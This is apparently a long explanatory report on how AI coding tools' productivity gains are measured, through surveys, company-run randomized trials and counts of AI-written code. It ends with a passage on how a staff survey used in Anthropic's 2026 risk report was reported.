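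METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result and corrected for it. Or they might have corrected too far, do different kinds of work, or have less freedom to shift towards the tasks on which AI helps most. If they corrected by the right amount, the other groups are too optimistic, but if AI is less suited to their work, the others may be right about their own jobs.

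METR also looked at the seven people who claimed a gain in value of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their accounts did not fit what it knew of AI agents. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this showed more output rather than more valuable output. It had too little information about the other two. METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven cases. That is a reason for caution about the 12x that some of Anthropic's staff later reported, although they were using a stronger model.

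METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median respondent would have sacrificed 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. This looks consistent with a large gain in productivity, but METR regards it as weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because most of the benefit of a faster employee goes to the employer. The answers also varied enormously. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The respondents may well be right about what the tools are worth to them. But most developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed them down on average, so attachment to a tool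 can't show how much time it saves.

### Whether the gap applies to AI companies in 2026

Researchers could in principle use the error METR measured in 2025 to correct later surveys. METR knows of no other study that asked people to estimate their gain and also measured it in the same terms. One trial is little evidence to base a correction on, and there is more than one way to apply it.

The developers believed that jobs took 80% of the time they would have taken by hand, but the jobs actually took 119%. The true time was about 1.49 times what they believed, or 39 percentage points more. Correcting other estimates by multiplying by 1.49 or by adding 39 points gives similar results for small reported gains but very different results for large ones. Someone who reports a 3x speedup believes that work takes 33% of the time it would take by hand. The first correction raises that to 50%, a speedup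 of 2x, while the second raises it to 72%, a speedup of 1.4x.

| Reported gain | If the true time is 1.49 times the believed time | If the true time is 39 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.0x | 0.9x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 12x | 8.1x | 2.1x |

The top row shows the 50% gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025. An error like the one METR measured a few months earlier would wipe out that gain under either method. In the bottom row, Anthropic's staff poll would still imply a real gain of at least 2x, but the two methods give answers that differ by a factor of almost four. Unlike METR's figures, the reported figures were not estimates of time on fixed tasks, so the table can only illustrate how much the result depends on the form of the error.

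As AI tools improve, developers are probably less likely to be wrong about whether the tools speed them up or slow them down. A developer who loses ten minutes on a one-hour job may not notice, but one who finishes a day's work in twenty minutes probably will. The size of the gain may still be at least as hard to judge as before. People who run several agents at once have trouble saying how long any one task took. They also do more work that they would never have done by hand, so they have no earlier experience to compare it with.

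How the gap between developers' perceived and measured speedup changes as AI improves also depends on its cause, which is still unknown. If developers overrated AI because they kept hoping the next suggestion would work, more reliable models should narrow the gap. If they overrated it because easier work felt faster, agents that do most of the work could widen it.

Staff at AI companies have stronger models and more practice than METR's developers had, and many of them know about the 2025 trial. But knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the error, since the machine-learning experts who predicted a 38% time saving included people working at leading AI companies. They were judging other people's work, but they had a detailed description of it and a cash reward for accuracy.

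Some evidence from 2026 that doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed suggests large gains. Kwa's estimate of the gain for Anthropic's researchers, based on the code they merge, is above 2x under every model he tries, if the quality of the code has not fallen. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. An agent that finishes nearly half of such tasks alone differs greatly from an assistant whose suggestions developers rejected more often than not. However, the success rate doesn't account for the time people spend finding and fixing the agents' failures.

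METR has since tried a design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. That is the gain from one model to its successor on a single task, so it can't be compared with what staff say they gain from having AI at all.

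## Randomized trials run by companies that sell the tool

METR sells no coding tool, but companies that make such tools have also run randomized trials. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot on freelance programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments with Copilot at Microsoft, which owns it, at the consulting firm Accenture, and at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested three AI features that Google had built for its own engineers. The tools date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly suggested code to a person who was typing, so the results are out of date as estimates of what AI can do, but they still help in judging how far to trust a trial run by the company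 that made the tool.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Paradis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 freelancers | 4,867 developers at three firms | 96 Google engineers |
| What chance decided | Who could use Copilot | Who got Copilot, or got it first | Who switched on the AI features |
| Outcome | Time to finish one set task | Pull requests per week | Time to finish one set task |
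| Result | 56% less time | 26% more | 21% less time |
| 95% interval | 21% to 89% less | 6% to 46% more | 40% less to 3% more |
| Authors' employers | Microsoft, GitHub, MIT | Microsoft, MIT, Princeton, Wharton School | Google |

Converted to speedups, a 56% cut in time is about 2.3x, a 21% cut is 1.27x, and 26% more pull requests is 1.26x if people worked the same hours. The two trials on companies' own staff therefore found similar gains, while the gain on GitHub's set task was nearly five times as large.

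### GitHub's test on one task

Peng and colleagues recruited 95 freelancers on Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. They assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They timed each freelancer from opening a private copy of the assignment until the code first passed all twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150 minutes. People with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and people without it took 161.

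Those averages leave out ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it who didn't complete the task and the survey. Dropouts can upset the balance that random assignment creates. If the slowest people in the group without Copilot gave up, the true saving was larger than 56%.

The choice of task is a bigger problem. Cui and colleagues point out that coding tools typically do better on work that is common in their training data. Copilot learned from public code on GitHub, and a simple web server is a textbook exercise. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may differ on other tasks and that they didn't examine code quality. Even so, they suggest that a 55.8% gain across the 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical jobs would have a notable effect on economic growth.

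The freelancers also estimated the gain. Those who had used Copilot put it at 35% on average, which was too low, whereas METR's developers guessed too high. But the control group, which had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also said 35% when asked how much it would have helped them. Using the tool seems to have had little influence on the estimates.

Other researchers kept relying on the 55.8% figure. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) used it to argue that Copilot's benefit is large and growing. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (July 2026) still listed the study behind it among those that "consistently indicate" a link between AI tools and higher productivity.

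### Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer

In the field experiments, developers did their normal jobs. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, choosing some individually and some by team. Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia in July 2023. The manufacturer gave it to all of its 3,054 developers in the autumn of 2023, starting with randomly chosen teams. Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments while he and his colleagues analysed the data.

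Many of the developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders the following February raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the gain for developers who used Copilot only because their company had offered it to them. Suppose the group with the offer completes 5% more pull requests than the other group, and a fifth of its members use Copilot. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the users must have gained 25%.

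The result depends heavily on the method, as these estimates from the same paper show:

| Method | Rise in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the offer alone, early months, Microsoft and Accenture | 4.7% | 3.6 |
| Developers before and after they started using Copilot, compared with others over the same period | 6.2% | 1.7 |
| Effect on users, all weeks counted equally | 18.7% | 15.1 |
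| Effect on users, more weight on weeks when the groups' use of Copilot differed most | 26.1% | 10.3 |

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. The headline figure is the highest of the four. Cui and colleagues have a good reason for preferring it, because the control groups eventually got Copilot too, and comparing the groups in weeks when both were using it gives little information about its effect. They accept that a manager who plans to offer the tool without requiring its use may care more about the effect of the offer, but they expect that effect to grow as more people use such tools.

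The combined estimate of 26% comes mostly from Microsoft's own staff. Cui and colleagues weighted each firm's estimate by its precision, so Microsoft's 27% counts for about 64% of the total, Accenture's 18% for 30%, and the manufacturer's 54% for 6%. Only Microsoft's estimate is clearly different from zero on its own.

Junior developers at Microsoft completed about 40% more pull requests with Copilot, and senior developers about 7% more. A smaller gain for senior developers would matter for AI companies, whose research staff are highly skilled, but the difference could be due to chance. In Google's trial, senior engineers gained slightly more than junior ones, and that difference could also be due to chance.

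Microsoft had to end its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. Developers in METR's second trial, which used much better tools, were also reluctant to work without AI.

### Google's engineers

Paradis and colleagues wanted a more realistic task than GitHub's. They recruited 96 engineers who had been at Google for at least a year and gave them ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. The task was to add a service that records messages from an imaginary product, and it was complete when all the tests passed. All the engineers were trained in the AI features before being randomly assigned to work with or without them. The three features completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and turned written instructions into code changes.

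Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. The 21% estimate adjusts for seniority, daily hours of coding and earlier use of AI tools, and its confidence interval includes zero. Without the adjustment, a test on the logarithm of the times gives a p-value of about 0.04.

The paper's summary overstates these results. It reports that AI "significantly shortened" the time developers took and that those who code more hours a day were faster with AI, although the second effect is no larger than its standard error. The paper concludes that the findings support continued investment in the features. All nine authors worked at Google, and they list evaluating their own team's tools as a source of bias they couldn't fully remove. Outsiders had no access to the tools, and Google's intellectual property rules made it hard to hire another firm to run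 the trial.

None of these trials tested agents, which can carry out a whole job with little supervision. METR's second trial allowed agents, but its estimates were consistent with AI making no difference. METR's later test on a fixed research task had no group working without AI.

### Trials that nobody outside can count

A company that randomly assigns its tool still decides which trials to run, which outcome to emphasize and whether to publish the results. Outsiders can't tell how many trials it left unpublished. If it publishes mainly the favourable ones, a useless tool can look good even if every published number is accurate.

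Suppose a company runs ten trials of a tool that has no effect, each about as precise as Google's. In a typical set, chance alone would make five trials show AI cutting the time, by 19%, 13%, 9%, 5% and 2%, and five show it adding 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 24%. If the company publishes only the most favourable trial, its paper will report a saving of 19%, with an interval from 39% less time to 6% more, which is close to what Google reported. Nothing suggests that Google hid any trials, but a reader who had only the paper could not tell whether it had.

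Hidden trials also reduce how much the published one should change a reader's mind. The next table gives how often the published trial would show a saving of at least 21%, both for a tool that has no effect and for a tool that saves 21%.

| | The only trial, published whatever it shows | The best of ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the tool has no effect | 4% | 36% |
| Chance if the tool saves 21% | 50% | 99.9% |
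| Likelihood ratio | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| Confidence of a reader who began at 50% | 92% | 74% |

The reader sees the same paper in both cases, so she can't tell which column applies unless she knows how many trials the company ran.

This kind of selection can't plausibly explain GitHub's 56%. If Copilot had no effect on the freelancers' speed, a result that favourable would appear about once in 1,200 trials, so the best of ten trials would reach it less than 1% of the time. The best of ten would reach the field experiments' 26% about 6% of the time. GitHub would have had to run hundreds of unpublished trials to have a good chance of getting its result from a tool that did nothing. More likely, the gain was real and the task suited the tool. A company knows its tool well enough to pick such a task, but it may do so without meaning to favour the tool, because short exercises with automatic tests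 are also the easiest to time.

A company can also choose among outcomes within a single trial. Peng (2024) added the three field experiments to a public register of economics experiments in October 2024, after they were over, under the title *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*. The entry lists six primary outcomes, including pull requests, commits (smaller saved changes) and the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeed. If a tool had no effect and the six outcomes were independent, there would be a 14% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant gain. Outcomes for the same developers tend to move together, so the actual chance is lower.

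Cui and colleagues' main result concerns pull requests, but they also report less favourable results. Commits rose 14%, which could be chance. The share of successful builds at Accenture fell by 17%, a drop that is probably not due to chance. They also disclose that nobody registered the experiments in advance.

### Unfavourable results that came out

Their paper also reports an earlier Copilot experiment, which Accenture began in April 2023 and abandoned after laying off 19,000 people, including 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot users completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests. The standard error was 37 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a very large loss to a gain of about 33%.

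Microsoft had stopped treating the experiment as active and had not recorded which members of the control group used Copilot before October. Cui and colleagues had to assume that none did, so they left the experiment out of their headline result. They described it in an appendix and reported that including it would lower the 26% to 21%. If they hadn't mentioned it, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect a fourth experiment. Other companies may well have dropped trials for equally ordinary reasons and never reported them.

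Google's paper is a milder example, since the company published a main estimate consistent with no effect and rejected two of its five hypotheses. Such cases show that companies release some of their disappointing results, but not what share.

### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has enough trials to measure how much the sponsor matters, and most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the international medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and devices with other trials. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

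Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rates the evidence for that figure as low quality. Their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did. Google's summary has the same fault, because it is more positive than its confidence interval supports.

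Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients, how completely they followed them up, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks of a study's quality can't explain the bias, so careful random assignment alone doesn't make a company's trial equivalent to an independent one. The similarity in outcome reporting offers some reassurance about choices made within a trial, but checks of published studies can't detect unpublished ones.

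A higher rate of favourable results doesn't show how much sponsors exaggerate the benefit, and sponsored and independent trials may also differ in other ways, such as which drugs they test. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reduced that problem in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* by comparing similar trials of the same treatments. Their preliminary estimate is that odds ratios in commercially funded trials were 0.90 times those in other trials (0.84 to 0.96). If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, commercially funded ones would typically find a cut of 28%. That exaggeration is modest, and far too small to make a useless product appear to halve the time a task takes.

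Results still tend to favour the sponsor when a company provides only part of the funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that they did so in 80% of trials with mixed funding, compared with 92% of those funded by companies alone. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that in animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, independent researchers reported larger benefits than companies did. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants an accurate answer. Accenture and the manufacturer were in a similar position, since they were testing Copilot to decide how widely to adopt it.

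Like drug companies, the makers of coding tools choose the questions and hold the data. But no regulator requires them to run a trial before selling a coding assistant, so they can publish a staff survey instead. Their trials also can't be blinded, because developers know whether they are using AI, and someone who expects to be faster may work harder.

The medical ratios still can't be used to correct the results of coding trials. Researchers calculated them by comparing hundreds of sponsored trials with independent trials of similar treatments, and coding tools have only a handful of either. METR found that AI slowed developers down, while GitHub and Google found that it sped them up. But the trials differed in their developers, code and tools, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in their results, if any, comes from who ran them.

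## Counts of AI-written code and merged changes

A company can count its code every month at almost no cost, using records its software already keeps, whereas a randomized trial needs people who are willing to work without AI. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* relies heavily on such counts. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day as in 2024. The essay also reports a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced 4x as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

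The 8x figure is imprecise because the essay uses two baselines. The introduction compares today's engineers with those of 2021–2025, while the body compares them with those of 2024. The figure can't be exactly right for both, because code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and climbed in 2025. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, 8x the five-year average would be 9.6x the 2024 level.

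### How a company decides that AI wrote the code

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production code that its software can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the 80% conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and the untraced lines include some that other software generated automatically.

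The essay's own numbers support this. If the typical engineer now merges eight lines for every line merged in 2024, and Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 20% comes to 1.6 lines. Engineers would then be writing up to 60% more code by hand than in 2024, but at least one employee quoted in the essay had written none for about five months. More likely, Claude or other software wrote a good part of those 1.6 lines.

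An earlier dispute shows how much the definition matters. In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that AI writing 90% of the code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, put the share nearer 50% of merged lines. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, would bring it closer to 90%. News reports on the June essay differed in the same way. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder published *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

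Google's figures depend on the definition too. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that AI completed 50% of the characters in the company's code, counting only characters that engineers typed or accepted from AI suggestions and leaving out pasted text. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, according to *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). The second figure was probably lower because it covered more of the code, including text that nobody typed or accepted from a suggestion.

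Pichai (2026) announced in *Cloud Next '26* that AI's share of Google's new code had reached 75% by April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives 25%, 50% and 75% as a single series. Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quotes Google's Paige Bailey, who defined the 50% figure as counting code that passed review, went into the codebase and stayed there. The series is a fair measure of the trend only if Google used one definition throughout, and the June 2024 figure shows that it has had more than one.

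Other companies use further measures, some of which *Google CEO says 75% of new code is AI generated* lists:

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2024 | 50% | Characters accepted from AI, out of those plus characters typed |
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated |
| Google, autumn 2025 | Over 50% | Code that passed review, went in and stayed in |
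| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers reviewed |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged production lines that the company can trace to Claude |
| Snap, 2026 | 65% | New code that AI generated |
| Meta, target for 2026 | 65% of engineers | Engineers who use AI for over 75% of the code they commit |

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes Meta as aiming for "similar levels" to Google's. But Meta's target covers only 65% of its engineers. If all its engineers committed the same amount of code and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet the target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code. A single engineer's share can be higher than any company's. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that the head of Claude Code had written no code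 himself for more than two months.

### Why code grows faster than useful work

Converting AI's share of code directly into a speedup overstates the gain, because AI also replaces code that people would have typed, and some of what it adds is worth little. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as before and AI's code came on top, total output would be 1/(1 − s) times the old level, where s is AI's share. A share of 80% would then mean 5x the output, and 90% would mean 10x. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would speed engineers up by less than 2x.

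Google said AI assisted with about 30% of its code in mid-2025, which the formula would convert to a 43% gain. In an interview covered by Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai explains why human coders still have the edge over AI*, Pichai put the gain in engineering speed for the same period at about 10%.

AI also tends to write more lines per change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company that labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. The labeled pull requests contained about 56% more lines than the same developers' other pull requests in the same month. The AI may have taken on bigger jobs or written longer code for the same job, but the line count rises either way. It rises again when someone rewrites the code a month later, because the new version is merged too. Line counts also don't measure quality, and Anthropic acknowledges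 that many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and only roughly equal by mid-2026.

Well-made code can still matter little, so a 90% share of AI-written code with a productivity gain below 2x would not have to mean that the quality of Anthropic's code had collapsed. A dashboard that works perfectly but that two people open once can add as many lines as a feature that thousands use. A reader of Redwood's post had argued that those figures would mean a collapse in quality, because engineers answer for whatever they merge.

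Human review then limits how much of the code becomes useful, as Amdahl's law would predict. An O'Reilly article cites Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, as saying that verification, review and security now hold her team up. The same article describes data from CircleCI, whose software builds and tests code automatically. Across 28 million automated runs, activity rose 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the version of the code it ships from, fell 7%. A minority of teams may still have shipped much more. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

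People can also get past the bottleneck by reviewing less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it examined, 79% of merged changes that people made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. By the company's estimate, roughly one in three of the bugs that caused earlier claude.ai incidents would not have got past this reviewer. As a company relies more on automated review, a merge becomes weaker evidence that a person judged the change worth having.

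### A company that tried to double its output

Anthropic's 8x figure comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so hiring, reorganised teams or new products could explain part of it. Hiring alone probably doesn't explain a sudden rise, though, because according to the essay, code per engineer stayed flat for four years while the company was growing.

He and colleagues separated the effect of AI from such changes, at least roughly. In June 2025 the technology chief of the company they studied told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

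It met its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

He and colleagues then compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising with use. Their preferred estimate of the total gain by April 2026 is 46%. Attributing the whole rise in output between the two dates to AI would have given 109%.

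The 46% could be too low or too high. Part of the company-wide rise that He and colleagues subtracted may have come from AI, and without the strict monthly adjustment their estimate is 1.72x. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains since adoption of 14% and 18%, though the 18% could be due to chance. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also point out that productive developers may use AI more, so some of the link between use and output may not be an effect of AI.

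A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number, for instance by splitting one change into three. The researchers checked for this and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence that developers weren't gaming the target but, as the researchers say, they don't measure what the added code was worth.

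The number of pull requests rose 3.1x while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed steady, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But this evidence is limited, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people were now reading less of the code.

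Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, which the count of merged changes doesn't reflect.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate code projects) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. A company that starts many new products will therefore probably see its counts rise faster than one that uses the same tools to maintain old software. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company they studied had generous budgets, many new repositories and a strong push from its leaders.

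### From code to software that people use

Mert Demirer, one of the economists who analysed the Copilot experiments at Microsoft and Accenture, has since studied later stages of software production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They then estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

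| Measure | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a release, which is a packaged version of the software that the developer offers for use. The second generation of agents, which includes Claude Code, is the most relevant to Anthropic. Those agents raised lines of code by 741%, or about 8.4x, almost the same as Anthropic's 8x. They raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

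Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, so one can hardly replace the other. With that elasticity, Kwa's formula gives an overall speedup of about 1.7x for a researcher who spent half her time coding and now codes 4x faster.

Demirer and colleagues didn't randomize who used the tools. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, and other changes between the two years could be mistaken for the effect of AI. To test for this, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and checked that adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption. Even so, they estimated that code completion raised commits by 36%, compared with 14% in the randomized experiments that Demirer helped to analyse.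 The populations differ and the 14% is imprecise, but the 36% may be too high. If it is, the true gain in releases could be lower than 30%.

They also looked at four software marketplaces: the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. MIT Sloan summarizes the finding as more releases with no matching increase in downloads or reviews. A growing share of new apps fails to reach even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor or people take time to find good ones, and the data don't show which.

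Downloads are the wrong final measure for AI companies. Most of the code that speeds up AI research stays inside the company, where it runs experiments or trains models, and Demirer and colleagues say their data leave out internal software. Although experiments don't need customers, they do need chips and someone to decide whether they were worth running and what the results mean. Gains in code therefore probably also shrink before they become research progress, though the size of the loss may be quite different.

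### What a count can establish

Counts have advantages over surveys and trials. Nobody has to remember how things were a year ago or guess how long a job would have taken by hand, and a company can apply one rule to years of old records. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them. Outsiders can count AI-written code too, at least where the code is public. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise AI-generated Python functions, so the same definition applies to every developer, whoever employs them.

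The counts show very clearly that Anthropic's engineers now work differently. They also show when the change happened, which surveys do badly. Code per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. Redwood Research is sceptical of the share of code written by AI as a measure of speed, but still thinks it is worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the speedup and gives some indication of where automation is heading. The counts could also have gone against the company, since a claim that engineers had become several times as productive would be hard to believe if merged code per person had stayed flat after Claude Code arrived.

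A count can't show how large the productivity gain is. The GitHub data show that 8x the code is compatible with 20% more releases, and it is equally compatible with researchers getting several times as much done. If 8x the code is about as likely with a gain of 1.2x as with a gain of 4x, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a reader who was undecided between the two should stay undecided. Worldwide totals also show how loosely code volume is tied to productivity. According to Anthropic's essay, GitHub was receiving commits at about 14 times the 2025 rate by mid-2026, and nobody would conclude that the world's programmers had become 14 times as productive.

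Anthropic argues that the rise in code fits the 4x from its poll. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who see their own merged code multiply will probably report a large gain. The poll's question was better than the one in the 2025 survey because it asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, which should exclude work that nobody would have done without Claude. But Anthropic thinks many respondents may not have considered such subtleties, and expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55x.

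The essay briefly includes a better measure, which is how much the product improved, regardless of how many lines of code that took. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other software uses Claude, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic offers the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude didn't save anyone four years of work.

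## The 16-person staff survey behind Anthropic's 2026 risk report

An AI company benefits commercially when its staff report large gains from its models, but in a safety assessment it benefits when they report small ones, because a model that can do research on its own calls for stricter safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey for such an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, though five had at first given answers suggesting it could.

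### What Anthropic needed to rule out

Anthropic's safety policy requires extra safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. At the time, one threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, a grade the company calls L4. For a model that reached it, Anthropic would have to show that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals.

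Answering yes would have meant little extra work for Anthropic, because it had already promised to write such a report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. But the actual answer also supported the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low" because of the model's limited abilities.

Anthropic used to settle such questions with automated tests. A model that fails an entry-level researcher's routine tasks can't replace that researcher, so failing the tests rules the threshold out, but a model that passes them may still be unable to do the whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster; Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. In the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic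 conceded that most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence. Its decision therefore rested "primarily on an internal survey", and it called the case for ruling the threshold out "more tenuous than for any previous model".

The blogger Zvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a staff survey once its usual method no longer worked. He added that every other company's system was worse.

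### How five answers became none

Anthropic asked the 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that feeds a model instructions and lets it act). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Some of these five had given inconsistent answers. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic messaged all five to clarify and reported that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report gave only the result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

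METR found that even this was inaccurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic disclosed in private correspondence. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted a no. METR considered the last column of this table the accurate version:

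| Answer | At first | As Anthropic reported it | As METR would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| No direct answer after follow-up | – | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic published the answers in the first column in the system card. The missing answer became known only because METR had access to unpublished material.

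### METR's objections to the survey
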